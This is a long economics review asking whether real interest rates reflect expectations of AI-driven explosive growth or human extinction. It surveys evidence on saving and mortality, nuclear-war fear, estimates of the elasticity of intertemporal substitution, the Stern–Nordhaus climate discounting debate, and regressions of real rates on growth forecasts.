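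People who expect shorter lives may spend less on education without saving less overall, because a degree, unlike other assets, can't be left to heirs. A student with the Huntington's gene who leaves college, for example, might put the money into a house for her family. Studies of schooling are therefore weaker evidence about demand for bonds than the Malawian evidence on savings.

Annuities also reduce the effect of individual mortality risk on saving. An annuity pays an income for life, and it can return more than a bond because the money left by customers who die early goes to those who live longer. If the annuity is fairly priced, someone with a higher risk of death earns a higher return, which offsets the reason to save less. Insurers can't do this for a risk that would kill all their customers together.

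None of the studies of individual savers measures an effect on interest rates. When a few people expect to die early and want to borrow, healthy people can lend to them at close to the usual rate. In the model, if everyone expects extinction, there are no such lenders, so the rate has to rise. Observations of individual savers cannot confirm this.

In the experiment by Ciancio and colleagues, respondents accepted that people in general would live longer but barely changed their expectations for themselves, probably because they relied on private knowledge of their own health. People might similarly accept an expert's estimate that humanity has a 10% chance of extinction but keep paying into their pensions as before. This would be a mistake, because knowing about one's own health doesn't protect against extinction, but it would still keep interest rates from rising. The researchers' guess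 about farm investment is more favourable to the argument. If people invest more when they expect their relatives to live longer, they would presumably invest less if they expected their relatives to die with them.

### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is the closest historical example of a danger that many people feared would kill them and their families together. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1992) cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans, at the end of 1983, put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%.

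Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Chow and colleagues give the sample size as 431 Americans. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less. The relationship held after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

Two studies looked at US national saving over time. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) measured the threat by press coverage and by the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. He found a large and statistically significant fall in private saving when the threat rose, but did not regard his tests as conclusive. He also suggested that nuclear fear might affect interest rates at different maturities.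 In *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, Russett and several co-authors (1994) also used a long series of opinion polls. They found that expectations of war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), Slemrod also compares nineteen rich countries between 1981 and 1984. He estimates that a 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate. That is suspiciously large. Even if an extra tenth of the population had expected to die immediately and lose forty years of life each, the average loss would be four years per person, which would lower the saving rate by 0.8 points by Baranov and Kohler's estimate. With only nineteen countries, some other difference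 between them could easily have produced the rest.

Chow and colleagues contradict themselves about this research. They write in the forum post that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less, but in the draft that a higher perceived risk was associated with more saving, both in the 1990 survey and in the American data over time. The original papers report less saving, so the post is right. The Doomsday Clock may have caused the confusion. More minutes to midnight mean less danger, so a positive correlation between minutes and saving is a negative one between danger and saving.

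Less saving fits the extinction argument, but even people who expected to survive a nuclear war might have saved less because they expected to lose their savings. A war would destroy houses, factories and perhaps the banking system. Chow and colleagues caution that a full nuclear war need not kill everyone and may be closer to an ordinary disaster. The Gallup answers are also hard to take literally as forecasts of extinction. If bond investors believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year real rate would rise by about seven percentage points. Real rates were high in the early 1980s, but central banks were then fighting inflation, which makes it hard to detect any effect of nuclear fear.

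Share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggest that investors did not expect human extinction. Chow and colleagues cite Burdekin and Siklos (2022), who collected daily prices from the United States, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. Chow and colleagues also cite Finer (2021), who found that the share prices of American companies fell further if their headquarters were more exposed to missiles in Cuba. Investors would have had no reason to distinguish between companies by location if they had feared extinction.

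### Longer lives, national saving and falling real rates

Life expectancy has risen in most countries, so if the theory is right, national saving should have risen and real interest rates should have fallen. Baranov and Kohler note that comparisons between countries generally find more saving where people live longer. But those countries also tend to be richer and to have different pension systems, either of which could affect how much people save. There is no consensus among studies of how HIV has affected national saving.

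Real interest rates fell over the decades before 2022, while people spent longer in retirement and populations aged. Chow and colleagues list both changes among the forces that may have moved rates. But most of the effect of longevity probably comes from the need to pay for retirement, and little from a lower chance of dying in any given year. For working-age adults in rich countries, that chance is well under 1%. Halving it from 0.4% to 0.2% would lower a saver's discount rate by only 0.2 percentage points, even if she cared nothing for her heirs. By contrast, someone who is retired for five more years has to cover five more years of spending without a wage.

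Expecting extinction would weaken both motives to save, because people who do not expect to reach old age have no retirement to pay for. The historical rise in life expectancy is therefore consistent with the argument, but it gives no reliable estimate of how far rates would rise. This is because population growth slowed and capital began to move more freely between countries over the same decades, and economists cannot easily separate the effects of these changes from that of longer lives.

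## How willing are people to shift consumption over time, and how much does the answer matter?

The effect of faster growth on interest rates, unlike that of extinction risk, depends heavily on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS, written ψ), which is the number of percentage points by which planned consumption growth rises when the real interest rate rises by one point. Suppose a household plans to consume 100 this year and 102 next year, and the real interest rate then rises by two points. If its EIS is 0.5, it will plan for 3% growth instead of 2%, for example by consuming about 99.5 this year and 102.5 next year.

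The argument about AI uses this relationship in reverse, from expected growth to the interest rate. In the Ramsey rule, the rate rises by the change in growth divided by the EIS, ψ, so a low EIS means a large rise. The table shows the effect of raising growth from 2% to 30%, with ρ at 1% and no risk of extinction.

| EIS (ψ) | η = 1/ψ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth | Rise in percentage points |
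|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 21% | 301% | 280 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5% | 61% | 56 |
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 31% | 28 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.3% | 21% | 19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2% | 16% | 14 |

The rate rises in every row, but the largest rise is twenty times the smallest. Chow and colleagues write in their 2023 draft that economists usually choose a value between 0.2 and 2, with macroeconomists tending to choose values below 1 and financial economists values above 1.

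The lowest and highest EIS values in the table both cause problems. An EIS of 0.1 gives a real rate of 21% in ordinary times, far above anything in modern data. With an EIS above 1, the interest rate during the boom is lower than the growth rate, so if the boom lasted forever, a fixed share of future output would be worth an infinite amount today. The last two rows therefore make sense only for a boom that eventually ends.

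### When the EIS matters most

The EIS makes the most difference when investors are nearly certain of a boom. In the earlier example, growth is 2% for twenty years and then 30% for ten. If investors are sure this will happen, the thirty-year yield rises by about 5 percentage points with an EIS of 2 and 93 points with an EIS of 0.1. But if they give the boom a 10% chance and otherwise expect growth to stay at 2%, the yield rises by 0.26 points with an EIS of 2 and 0.35 points with an EIS of 0.1.

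The two results are close because the bond's payment can't be worth less than nothing. After the boom, people are sixteen times richer than they would otherwise have been. With an EIS of 2, the payment is then worth a quarter as much to them as it would be without the boom, and with an EIS of 0.1 it is worth practically nothing. Either way, most of the bond's price comes from the 90% chance that the boom doesn't happen. Even if the probability of a boom is 50%, the yield rises by 1.6 points with an EIS of 2 and 2.3 points with an EIS of 0.1. The dispute over the EIS therefore matters little for whether low rates rule out a modest chance of explosive growth.

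The dispute matters more for inferring changes in expected growth from small movements in yields. Andrews and Farboodi assume a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, which implies an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 0.5 in the standard model. They then calculate that the fall in yields around the average AI model release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth. Under the Ramsey rule, the same fall in yields would imply a fall of about 0.15 points with an EIS of 1.5 and 0.01 points with an EIS of 0.1.

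### Estimates from consumption and interest rates

The most cited estimate comes from the economist Robert Hall (1988), who compared the growth of American consumption with real returns over time. Most later researchers have used the same kind of equation:

Δc = α + ψr + ε

Here Δc is consumption growth, r is the real return over the same period, α is a constant, and ε is everything else that affects consumption growth. Hall concluded that the EIS was unlikely to be much above 0.1.

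The equation is hard to estimate because r and ε move together. Good economic news can raise both consumption and returns in the same quarter, and in a simple regression the extra consumption would look like a response to the returns. Researchers try to avoid this by using only the part of the return that people could have predicted from earlier data. Real returns are hard to predict, so that part is small and the estimates are imprecise.

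Some researchers turn the equation around and regress returns on consumption growth to estimate η. With perfect data, both methods would give the same EIS. But Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, find that the reversed equation gives EIS estimates about 0.5 higher on average, other things equal, a gap as large as the average estimate.

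An estimate near zero can also mean that the theory doesn't apply. A family with no savings and no access to credit spends what it earns whatever the interest rate, so its measured EIS is about zero. Because the family can't move money between years, its consumption doesn't follow the Euler equation, and its near-zero EIS doesn't imply that expected growth would send interest rates to infinity.

Annette Vissing-Jørgensen (2002) estimated the EIS separately for American households that owned financial assets and those that didn't. She found an EIS of 0.3 to 0.4 for stockholders, 0.8 to 1 for bondholders, and much lower values for everyone else. The bondholder figures are especially relevant to an argument about bond yields. They imply that real interest rates would rise by 28 to 35 percentage points if growth went from 2% to 30%.

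### Mortgages and surveys

*Estimating the elasticity of intertemporal substitution using mortgage notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues, 2020) uses a feature of British mortgages that gives similar households very different incentives to borrow. Lenders charge a higher rate on the whole loan once it passes certain fractions of the home's value. Suppose a family with a £200,000 home can borrow £150,000 at 3% or £152,000 at 3.25%. The larger loan costs £440 more a year in interest, so the family effectively pays 22% on the last £2,000.

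A family willing to consume a little less now can avoid this cost by borrowing no more than the threshold. Many do, so loans pile up just below each threshold. The more willing people are to shift consumption, the larger the pile should be. From its size, Best and colleagues estimate an EIS of about 0.1. The estimate is low even though many families respond, because the incentive is so strong that even rather unwilling borrowers would respond to it. Their method avoids the problem that economic news moves consumption and interest rates together. But it measures people who are borrowing a large share of their home's value, who may be quite different from the people and institutions that hold government bonds.

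Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2022) instead used a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks Americans how much they expect prices and their own spending to rise. Savers face similar nominal interest rates, so someone who expects higher inflation expects a lower real rate. The researchers compared people's answers to estimate how planned spending growth varies with the expected real rate, without having to guess what people expected. They found an EIS of about 0.5. People's actual spending may still differ from their plans.

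Financial economists often instead choose an EIS that makes their model fit asset prices. Bansal and Yaron (2004) used 1.5 in an influential model of stock returns. This is indirect evidence about how people behave, since a different model can fit the same prices with a different value. Kozliakov, Marin and Singh (2026), in *Can Models with Idiosyncratic Risk Solve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, use an EIS of 0.2 and find that the consumption of households with fairly high incomes but little wealth is volatile enough to explain 94% of the extra return that American stocks have earned per unit of risk. For their draft, Chow and colleagues regressed interest rates on expected growth and found an average η of 0.53, which suggests an EIS at the high end, about 1.9.

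### What the published estimates show together

Havranek and colleagues collected 2,735 estimates of the EIS from 169 published studies covering 104 countries. The average is 0.5, or 0.7 if each study counts equally. They left out the 2.5% of estimates above 10 or below −10, which arise mainly because the reversed equation requires dividing by a number that may be close to zero.

The averages differ greatly between countries. Among the six countries with more than 50 estimates each, the average is 0.9 for Japan, 0.6 for the United States, 0.5 for Britain, 0.4 for Canada, 0.2 for Israel and 0.1 for Sweden. If these averages were right, growth of 30% would raise the real rate by 31 percentage points in Japan and 280 in Sweden. Such a gap would be unlikely to last, because capital can move between the two countries. It is also hard to believe that Swedes are nine times less willing than the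 Japanese to shift consumption. Even among studies of Japan alone, the ranges of estimates often don't overlap.

Some of the variation is related to wealth and asset ownership, though. After adjusting for 30 features of study design, Havranek and colleagues find that the EIS is 0.24 higher where the share of people who own stocks is 10 percentage points higher. Studies that look only at rich people or asset holders also report higher values, by 0.21 to 0.35 depending on which countries are included. This may be because poor people spend most of their money on necessities, which they can't easily put off, or because people who own assets pay more attention to returns.

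All these averages are probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish positive estimates than negative ones. A negative EIS would mean that people save less when saving pays better, purely because of the change in relative prices, which makes no sense in theory. A researcher who gets a negative estimate may therefore suspect a mistake and try another method. But if the true value is close to zero, chance alone will produce many negative estimates, and discarding them raises the average of the rest.

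This kind of selection makes imprecise studies report higher values on average than precise ones, because only their high estimates are reported. Without it, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the same average as precise ones. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015) uses this pattern to estimate what the average would be if researchers reported every result. Havranek finds that selective reporting raises the average by about 0.5. The corrected average is zero for studies of national data, and 0.3 to 0.4 for studies of individual households that own assets. He concludes that values above 0.8 are inconsistent with most of the evidence.

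If 0.3 to 0.4 is right for the people who hold bonds, expecting 30% growth with certainty would raise interest rates by 70 to 93 percentage points, two or three times the 28 points in the forum post's example. However, Havranek's correction removes only the bias from selective reporting, so the estimate could still be wrong if most of the underlying studies use the wrong model. *Intertemporal Substitution In Consumption*, a literature review in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, argues that several departures from the standard model favour considerably higher values.

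### Separating time from risk

In the standard model, η also measures relative risk aversion, which is how strongly people dislike gambling with their consumption. It measures both because, in isoelastic utility, η alone sets how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If marginal utility falls quickly, people dislike large differences in consumption, whether between years or between possible outcomes. An EIS of 0.5 therefore implies a relative risk aversion of 2, and changing one changes the other.

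Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the world economy, illustrates risk aversion with a bet. A person with an η of 2 is indifferent between keeping her current consumption and taking an even chance of doubling it or losing a third of it. With an EIS of 0.1, η is 10, and she would refuse the bet if the potential loss were more than about 7%. With an EIS of 1.5, she would accept it even if the potential loss were 58%. Few investors tolerate that much risk, so a financial economist who believes the EIS is high needs a model that separates risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption over time.

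Recursive preferences, which economists also call Epstein–Zin preferences after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, do this by using a second number, γ, for risk aversion. A person first works out how good her uncertain future is. She does this by finding the certain level of wellbeing, Q, that she would accept in exchange for it:

Q = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

Here V′ is her wellbeing from next year onwards, and E is the average over everything that might happen. If she dislikes risk more, γ is higher and Q is lower. She then combines Q with this year's consumption, C, and here only her EIS matters:

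V = [(1 − β)C^(1−1/ψ) + βQ^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

The formulas are called recursive because V′ has the same form as V, one year later. If γ equals 1/ψ, they describe the same choices as isoelastic utility.

Chow and colleagues note in the draft that the EIS still determines how expected growth affects interest rates under these preferences. But risk aversion now has its own influence through precautionary saving. If yearly consumption growth is lognormal and independent from one year to the next, and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is

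r = ρ + g/ψ − ½[γ + (γ − 1)/ψ]Var

Bansal and Yaron combined an EIS of 1.5 with a risk aversion of 10, which makes the last term 8 times the variance. In ordinary times, with average growth and its standard deviation both at 2%, the term lowers the interest rate by only 0.3 points, to about 2%. If AI raises average growth to 30% and the standard deviation to 15%, the rate becomes 1 + 20 − 18 = 3%, only about 1 point higher than in ordinary times. With isoelastic utility and the same EIS, it would be about 20.5%.

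In this example, consumption would fall in only about one year in forty. Under isoelastic utility with η at 1, cancelling the effect of 30% growth required a standard deviation of 75% and a real chance of severe losses. With recursive preferences, people can be quite willing to shift consumption over time and still save heavily as a precaution. The table's prediction that rates rise therefore depends on uncertainty staying moderate. It also depends on treating everyone as a single saver, because in the model posted on Marginal Revolution, where people differ, rates fall despite faster growth.

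### Growth far outside the data

Economists have estimated the EIS from changes of a few percentage points in interest rates and consumption growth. Applying their estimates to growth of 30% assumes that the EIS stays the same as people become many times richer. When the EIS is small, this assumption leads to absurd results. Even without any impatience, someone with an EIS of 0.1 who expects to consume twenty times as much in ten years would give up $10 trillion then for one extra dollar now.

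There is some evidence that the EIS is not constant. Crossley and Low (2011) tested the assumption and rejected it, according to Havranek and colleagues, and the higher values for rich people suggest that it may rise with income. Necessities could explain this. If a person's wellbeing depends on the logarithm of her consumption above some minimum, and that minimum is half of her current consumption, her EIS is 0.5. If her consumption then rises tenfold while the minimum stays the same, her EIS rises to 0.95.

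Interest rates would then rise by less than today's EIS suggests. If the tenfold increase takes ten years, growth adds about 29 percentage points to the yearly interest rate, compared with 46 if the EIS had stayed at 0.5. The EIS could also fall. If people ran out of things they wanted to buy, marginal utility would drop faster as they became richer, and interest rates would rise by more.

Epoch AI had to choose an η for this kind of growth when it built *GATE*, a model in which an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, including investment in computer chips and AI research. A higher η makes the planner less willing to give up consumption now for a much richer future, so it invests less in AI. Epoch AI starts from the average US estimate of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 0.594, which corresponds to an η of about 1.7. It then lowers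 η to 1.5 because it expects incomes to grow rapidly, and notes that a well-known model of the US economy uses the same value. The default in its table of parameters is 1.45. Under the Ramsey rule, an η of 1.45 would raise the real interest rate by about 41 percentage points if growth went from 2% to 30%. Users can set η anywhere from 1 to 6, which gives a range of 28 to 168 points.

The adjustment for income is small compared with the growth that *GATE* can simulate. Epoch AI assumes that each doubling of income raises the EIS by about 0.13, so raising the EIS from 0.594 to 0.667 accounts for a little over half a doubling. At 30% growth, income would rise that much in about a year and a half. The evidence for the adjustment is also weak. It comes mostly from differences between countries, and the effect of income is only borderline significant. When Havranek and colleagues add stock ownership,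 the effect of income shrinks and is no longer significant.

Epoch AI also starts from an average that isn't corrected for selective reporting. The corrected values for asset holders, 0.3 to 0.4, would put η between 2.5 and 3.3. The paper calls η "relative risk aversion" although it bases the number on estimates of the EIS. The distinction doesn't matter in the basic version of *GATE*, where the planner knows the future. But users can make the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation will require, and η then also determines how cautious the planner is about that risk.

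## What do disputes over climate discounting show about choosing the parameters?

Climate economists have argued for decades about how to choose the parameters of the Ramsey rule. Epoch AI made a similar choice for its imaginary planner. Climate economists use the rule to work out how much people should pay today to prevent damage to their descendants. The rule gives a discount rate, which converts future damage into a value today, just as a yield converts a bond's future payment into a price. At 3%, $103 of damage next year counts as $100 today.

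### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The Stern Review set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3% a year, the discount rate was 0.1 + 1.3 = 1.4%. Stern thought impatience deserved no weight, so his 0.1% is strictly an extinction hazard, λ, included only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits.

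William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, set ρ at 1.5% and η at 2. With growth of 2%, his discount rate was 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. Because discounting compounds, the difference between his rate and Stern's has a large effect over a century. If climate change will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, preventing it is worth $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's, about fifty times less.

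Both parameters contribute to this difference. Raising only ρ from Stern's value to Nordhaus's would lower the $249 billion to $63 billion, raising only η would lower it to $70 billion, and raising both would lower it to $18 billion. The rest of the difference comes from Nordhaus's faster growth.

Several commentators described Stern's discount rate as close to zero. In a blog post, *Close to zero?* (2006), the economist John Quiggin objected that they had confused the discount rate with ρ. Almost all of Stern's 1.4% rate comes from growth. In *Reviewing the Stern Review again* (2006), Quiggin explains that Stern's η of 1 gives a 1% change in income the same value whenever it happens and whoever receives it. Losing $100 is then as bad for someone who earns $10,000 as losing $1,000 is for someone who earns $100,000.

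### Ethical choices or market evidence

Stern's prescriptive approach treats the parameters as ethical choices. The best argument for it is that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever she is born. With ρ at 1.5%, the wellbeing of someone living a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as that of someone alive today, purely because of the date. Market interest rates can't justify this, because people who aren't born yet take no part in the markets that set them. The rates reflect how living people trade off their own consumption over time, and perhaps their children's, but not what they owe to strangers in the next century.

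Someone who treats the parameters as ethical choices can still reject a ρ near zero. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn criticise Stern for ignoring agent-relative ethics, which they trace to David Hume. On this view, people may care more about those close to them, such as their own children, than about distant strangers. Beckerman and Hepburn think most people around the world probably agree.

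Nordhaus takes a descriptive approach, choosing parameters that fit how people save and what they earn on their investments. The best argument for this is that preventing climate damage has to compete with other ways of helping future people. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of damage in a century. The project is worthwhile at Stern's discount rate, because preventing that damage is worth $25 billion today. But if the same $10 billion could earn 5.5% a year for a century, it would grow to about $2.1 trillion, which our descendants would much prefer.

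This argument assumes that someone would invest the money, that nobody would spend it for a hundred years, and that the return would last. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that many economists had overlooked problems with market information and paid too little attention to how large the damage might be. The size of the damage affects the discount rate. If climate change stopped economic growth, even Nordhaus's parameters would give a rate of only 1.5%.

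Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's parameters lead to absurd policies. In a passage that the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes, he imagines a "wrinkle" in the climate that will destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of the world's yearly consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it.

A rough calculation shows why the sum is so large. The damage is a fixed share of output, so it grows as fast as the economy. When η is 1, this growth cancels the discounting for growth, leaving only the 0.1% rate of pure time preference. At that rate, a permanent yearly loss is worth a thousand times the loss in one year, or 10% of a year's output. The delay of nearly two centuries lowers this to about 8%. That is roughly half of Nordhaus's figure, but still an enormous amount to pay to prevent such a small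 loss. With Nordhaus's own parameters, removing the wrinkle would be worth less than $1 billion. Someone who accepts Stern's ethics might reply that the loss is not small, because it continues forever.

Nordhaus (2006) concluded in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's call for immediate, drastic emissions cuts depends decisively on his low discount rate. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) also doubted such a low rate, but thought economists were much less sure than they seemed about which interest rate should replace it.

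### What experts and governments use

Experts agree more about the discount rate than about how to derive it. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked over 200 of them about the rate governments should use for long-term projects and about its components, such as pure time preference. The median answer for the risk-free rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. In their working paper, individual recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%. Most experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a rate.

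The United States government takes its discount rates from markets. Circular A-4, its guidance on evaluating regulations, has used 3% and 7% for most of the time since 2003. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) explained that the 3% rate came from the real return on long-term government debt, used as a measure of how savers discount future consumption. The 7% rate was the return on private capital, used for projects that displace private investment. Looking at markets therefore does not settle which rate to use, but for an argument about bond yields, the return on government debt is the relevant one.

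*Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article, describes how the government lowered the 3% rate to 2% and dropped the 7% rate in November 2023. Instead of using the 7% rate, agencies were to adjust directly for the extra value of any private investment that a project displaced. In January 2025 the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered officials to revoke the new guidance and bring back the 2003 version. The table applies each rate to the same $1 trillion of damage in 100 years.

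| Discount rate | Who uses or used it | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $249 billion |
| 2% | US guidance of 2023, now revoked | $138 billion |
| 3% | Current US guidance, lower rate | $52 billion |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus | $4.7 billion |
| 7% | Current US guidance, higher rate | $1.2 billion |

Britain moved the other way in 2003, when HM Treasury switched from market returns to the Ramsey rule for its Green Book, the manual that officials use to assess public projects. It set ρ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic risk, giving a discount rate of 3.5%. The University of York (2026) reported that the government lowered the rate to 3% in autumn 2026, after a review by two economists, one of them from York.

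Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) kept ρ at 0.5% but lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised η to 1.25. It also subtracted half a percentage point for precautionary saving against rare economic disasters. The result was 0.5 + 1.875 − 0.5 = 1.875%. Freeman and Groom compared this with real yields on British government bonds, international guidelines and a survey, and settled on 2%. They then added one percentage point for the riskiness of a typical public project.

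Freeman and Groom recommend raising η partly for consistency. The Green Book had used an η of 1 to compare people at different dates but 1.3 to compare rich and poor people today. They recommend 1.25 for both, so that an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. If η is an ethical judgement about inequality, there is little reason for it to depend on whether the richer person is alive now or in fifty years.

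Freeman and Groom also recommend lower rates for later years: 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. Under this schedule, preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now would be worth $78 billion today, compared with $51 billion under the old one. Their main reason is that nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in the long run. Weitzman and the economist Christian Gollier developed the theory behind declining rates, which averages over possible discount rates.

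### Many parameters fit the same interest rate

Someone who takes the descriptive approach has two parameters to choose but only one interest rate to match. Suppose growth is 2% and the real rate is 4%. Each row of the table fits both figures.

| ρ | η | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 | 4% | 18% |
| 2% | 1 | 4% | 32% |
| 0% | 2 | 4% | 60% |

For climate policy, the choice between these rows makes little difference as long as growth stays near 2%. All three give a discount rate of 4%, so $1 trillion of damage a century from now is valued at about $20 billion today. But at 30% growth, the highest rate in the table is more than three times the lowest. The agreement Drupp and colleagues found among experts on today's rate therefore doesn't imply agreement about how an AI boom would change it.

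The growth rate inferred from interest rates also depends on η. If higher expected growth alone raised the real rate from 4% to 6%, investors would now expect 6% growth with an η of 0.5, but only 3% with an η of 2.

Fast growth also changes which parameter matters most. At 30% growth, Stern's parameters give a rate of 30.1% and Nordhaus's give 61.5%. Of the 31.4-point difference, 30 points come from their disagreement about η and only 1.4 from their disagreement about ρ, which attracted most of the moral argument.

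### Where the climate precedent fails

The argument about AI and interest rates predicts what investors do, so only the descriptive approach applies. If bond investors discount the wellbeing of future generations, bond prices will reflect their impatience, even if Stern is right that people should not discount it. For the same reason, the 2% that experts recommend to governments is not evidence about investors' preferences. An economist who finds an η of 2 morally attractive still needs evidence that people save as if η were 2.

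The AI argument also runs in the opposite direction from climate discounting. A climate economist uses parameters and a growth forecast to calculate a discount rate, then uses that rate to recommend a policy. Chow and colleagues start with a market interest rate and use parameters to infer what investors expect. A government that chooses a poor discount rate will spend too much or too little on preventing climate damage, whereas Chow and colleagues will misjudge what investors believe if they choose a poor value of η.

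Freeman and Groom suggest something close to this second kind of reasoning. They advise the Treasury that a large gap between real bond yields and the rate it calculates contains information about the economy and may be a reason to revise the growth forecast. With their parameters, the 2.2% yield on thirty-year British bonds in June 2026 fits expected growth of about 1.8% a year. But they blame the large gap of earlier years on special factors in financial markets, including the Bank of England's bond purchases, so they do not treat every gap as evidence about growth.

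Choosing parameters to fit today's interest rate, as a climate economist might reasonably do, would also make the AI argument circular. Suppose the real rate is 4% and η is 1. An economist who assumes that investors expect 2% growth will conclude that ρ is 2%. But if investors are not impatient at all and expect 4% growth because of AI, the rate will also be 4%. The economist would mistake their optimism for impatience, and would then use the wrong ρ to conclude that they expect nothing unusual. To avoid this, economists have to get the parameters from other evidence, such as studies of how households respond to interest rates, or how far real rates moved in periods when growth expectations changed.

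## Have higher growth expectations gone with higher real interest rates?

Over the last few decades, real interest rates have tended to be higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report this from data on dozens of countries, with detailed results in their November 2023 draft. But studies that go back a century or more mostly find a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Part of the disagreement is over how to measure past real rates.

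### Measuring past real rates

A lender in 1900 knew the nominal rate on a bond but had to guess future inflation, and economists today have to estimate that guess. They usually predict inflation from its recent values and subtract that prediction from the nominal rate. Chow and colleagues object that lenders look ahead. In September 2023, American prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, so a backward-looking formula would have predicted roughly the same for the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The formula would have underestimated the one-year real rate by about one percentage point.

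Chow and colleagues avoid the problem by using the ten-year yields of inflation-linked bonds, which they have for fourteen countries. For a sample of 89 countries, they subtract ten-year inflation forecasts from ten-year nominal yields. The inflation forecasts come from Consensus Economics' surveys of professional forecasters, which also provide ten-year forecasts of GDP and consumption growth. The surveys took place twice a year until 2014 and have been quarterly since.

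They also have to remove the extra yield that lenders demand from governments that might default. For 62 countries they have the price of credit default swaps, which insure a bond against default. If the insurance costs a share S of the bond's value each year, and lenders recover a share R after a default, the probability of a default within T years is about

P = 1 − exp(−S × T/(1 − R))

Chow and colleagues assume that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default, convert the ten-year probability of default into a yearly one, and subtract it from the yield, which removes too much. If the insurance costs 1% a year, their formula gives a 22% chance of default within ten years, or more than 2% a year. But lenders who expect to get 60% of their money back need only about one extra point of yield to cover that risk. The excess is largest for risky countries, many of them poor and growing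 fast, so it probably makes the link with growth look weaker than it is. They report in the draft that subtracting the insurance cost itself, which is the better method, still gives a significant positive link.

### Real rates and growth forecasts

The basic regression fits a straight line, r = α + βg, to each country's real rate and its expected growth at each survey date. The slope β would equal η in the Ramsey rule if nothing else that affects interest rates moved with growth. Chow and colleagues fit the line to the levels of the two variables and to their changes from one survey to the next, over two years, and over five years. Each cell of the table gives the slope, followed by the number of observations and R², the share of the variation in real rates that the line accounts for.

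| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP | Linked bonds, consumption | Nominal minus forecast inflation, GDP | Nominal minus forecast inflation, consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (418; 0.21) | 0.65 (396; 0.27) | 0.19 (2,036; 0.01) | 0.19 (1,704; 0.01) |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 (389; 0.06) | 0.50 (370; 0.02) | 0.42 (1,945; 0.01) | 0.23 (1,636; 0.01) |
| Two-year change | 0.41 (293; 0.03) | 0.44 (284; 0.05) | 0.33 (1,546; 0.01) | 0.28 (1,326; 0.02) |
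| Five-year change | 0.40 (183; 0.03) | 0.63 (183; 0.10) | 0.89 (1,009; 0.04) | 0.82 (890; 0.08) |

All sixteen slopes are positive, and fifteen are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's real rate cancels out in the changes. The twelve slopes estimated from changes average 0.53.

The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because the tests account for correlation between successive observations from one country but not for shocks that hit many countries at once, such as a global recession. The fitted interest rates are also hard to believe. With inflation-linked bonds, the fitted line for GDP gives a real rate of −0.9% for a country that expects 2% growth. Under the Ramsey rule, that would require people to prefer later consumption to earlier consumption.

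The low R² values mean that growth forecasts explain little of the movement in real rates, at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Other forces can move rates by a percentage point or more. For example, many estimates of the American natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, finds that news about AI and government debt does not explain the rise.

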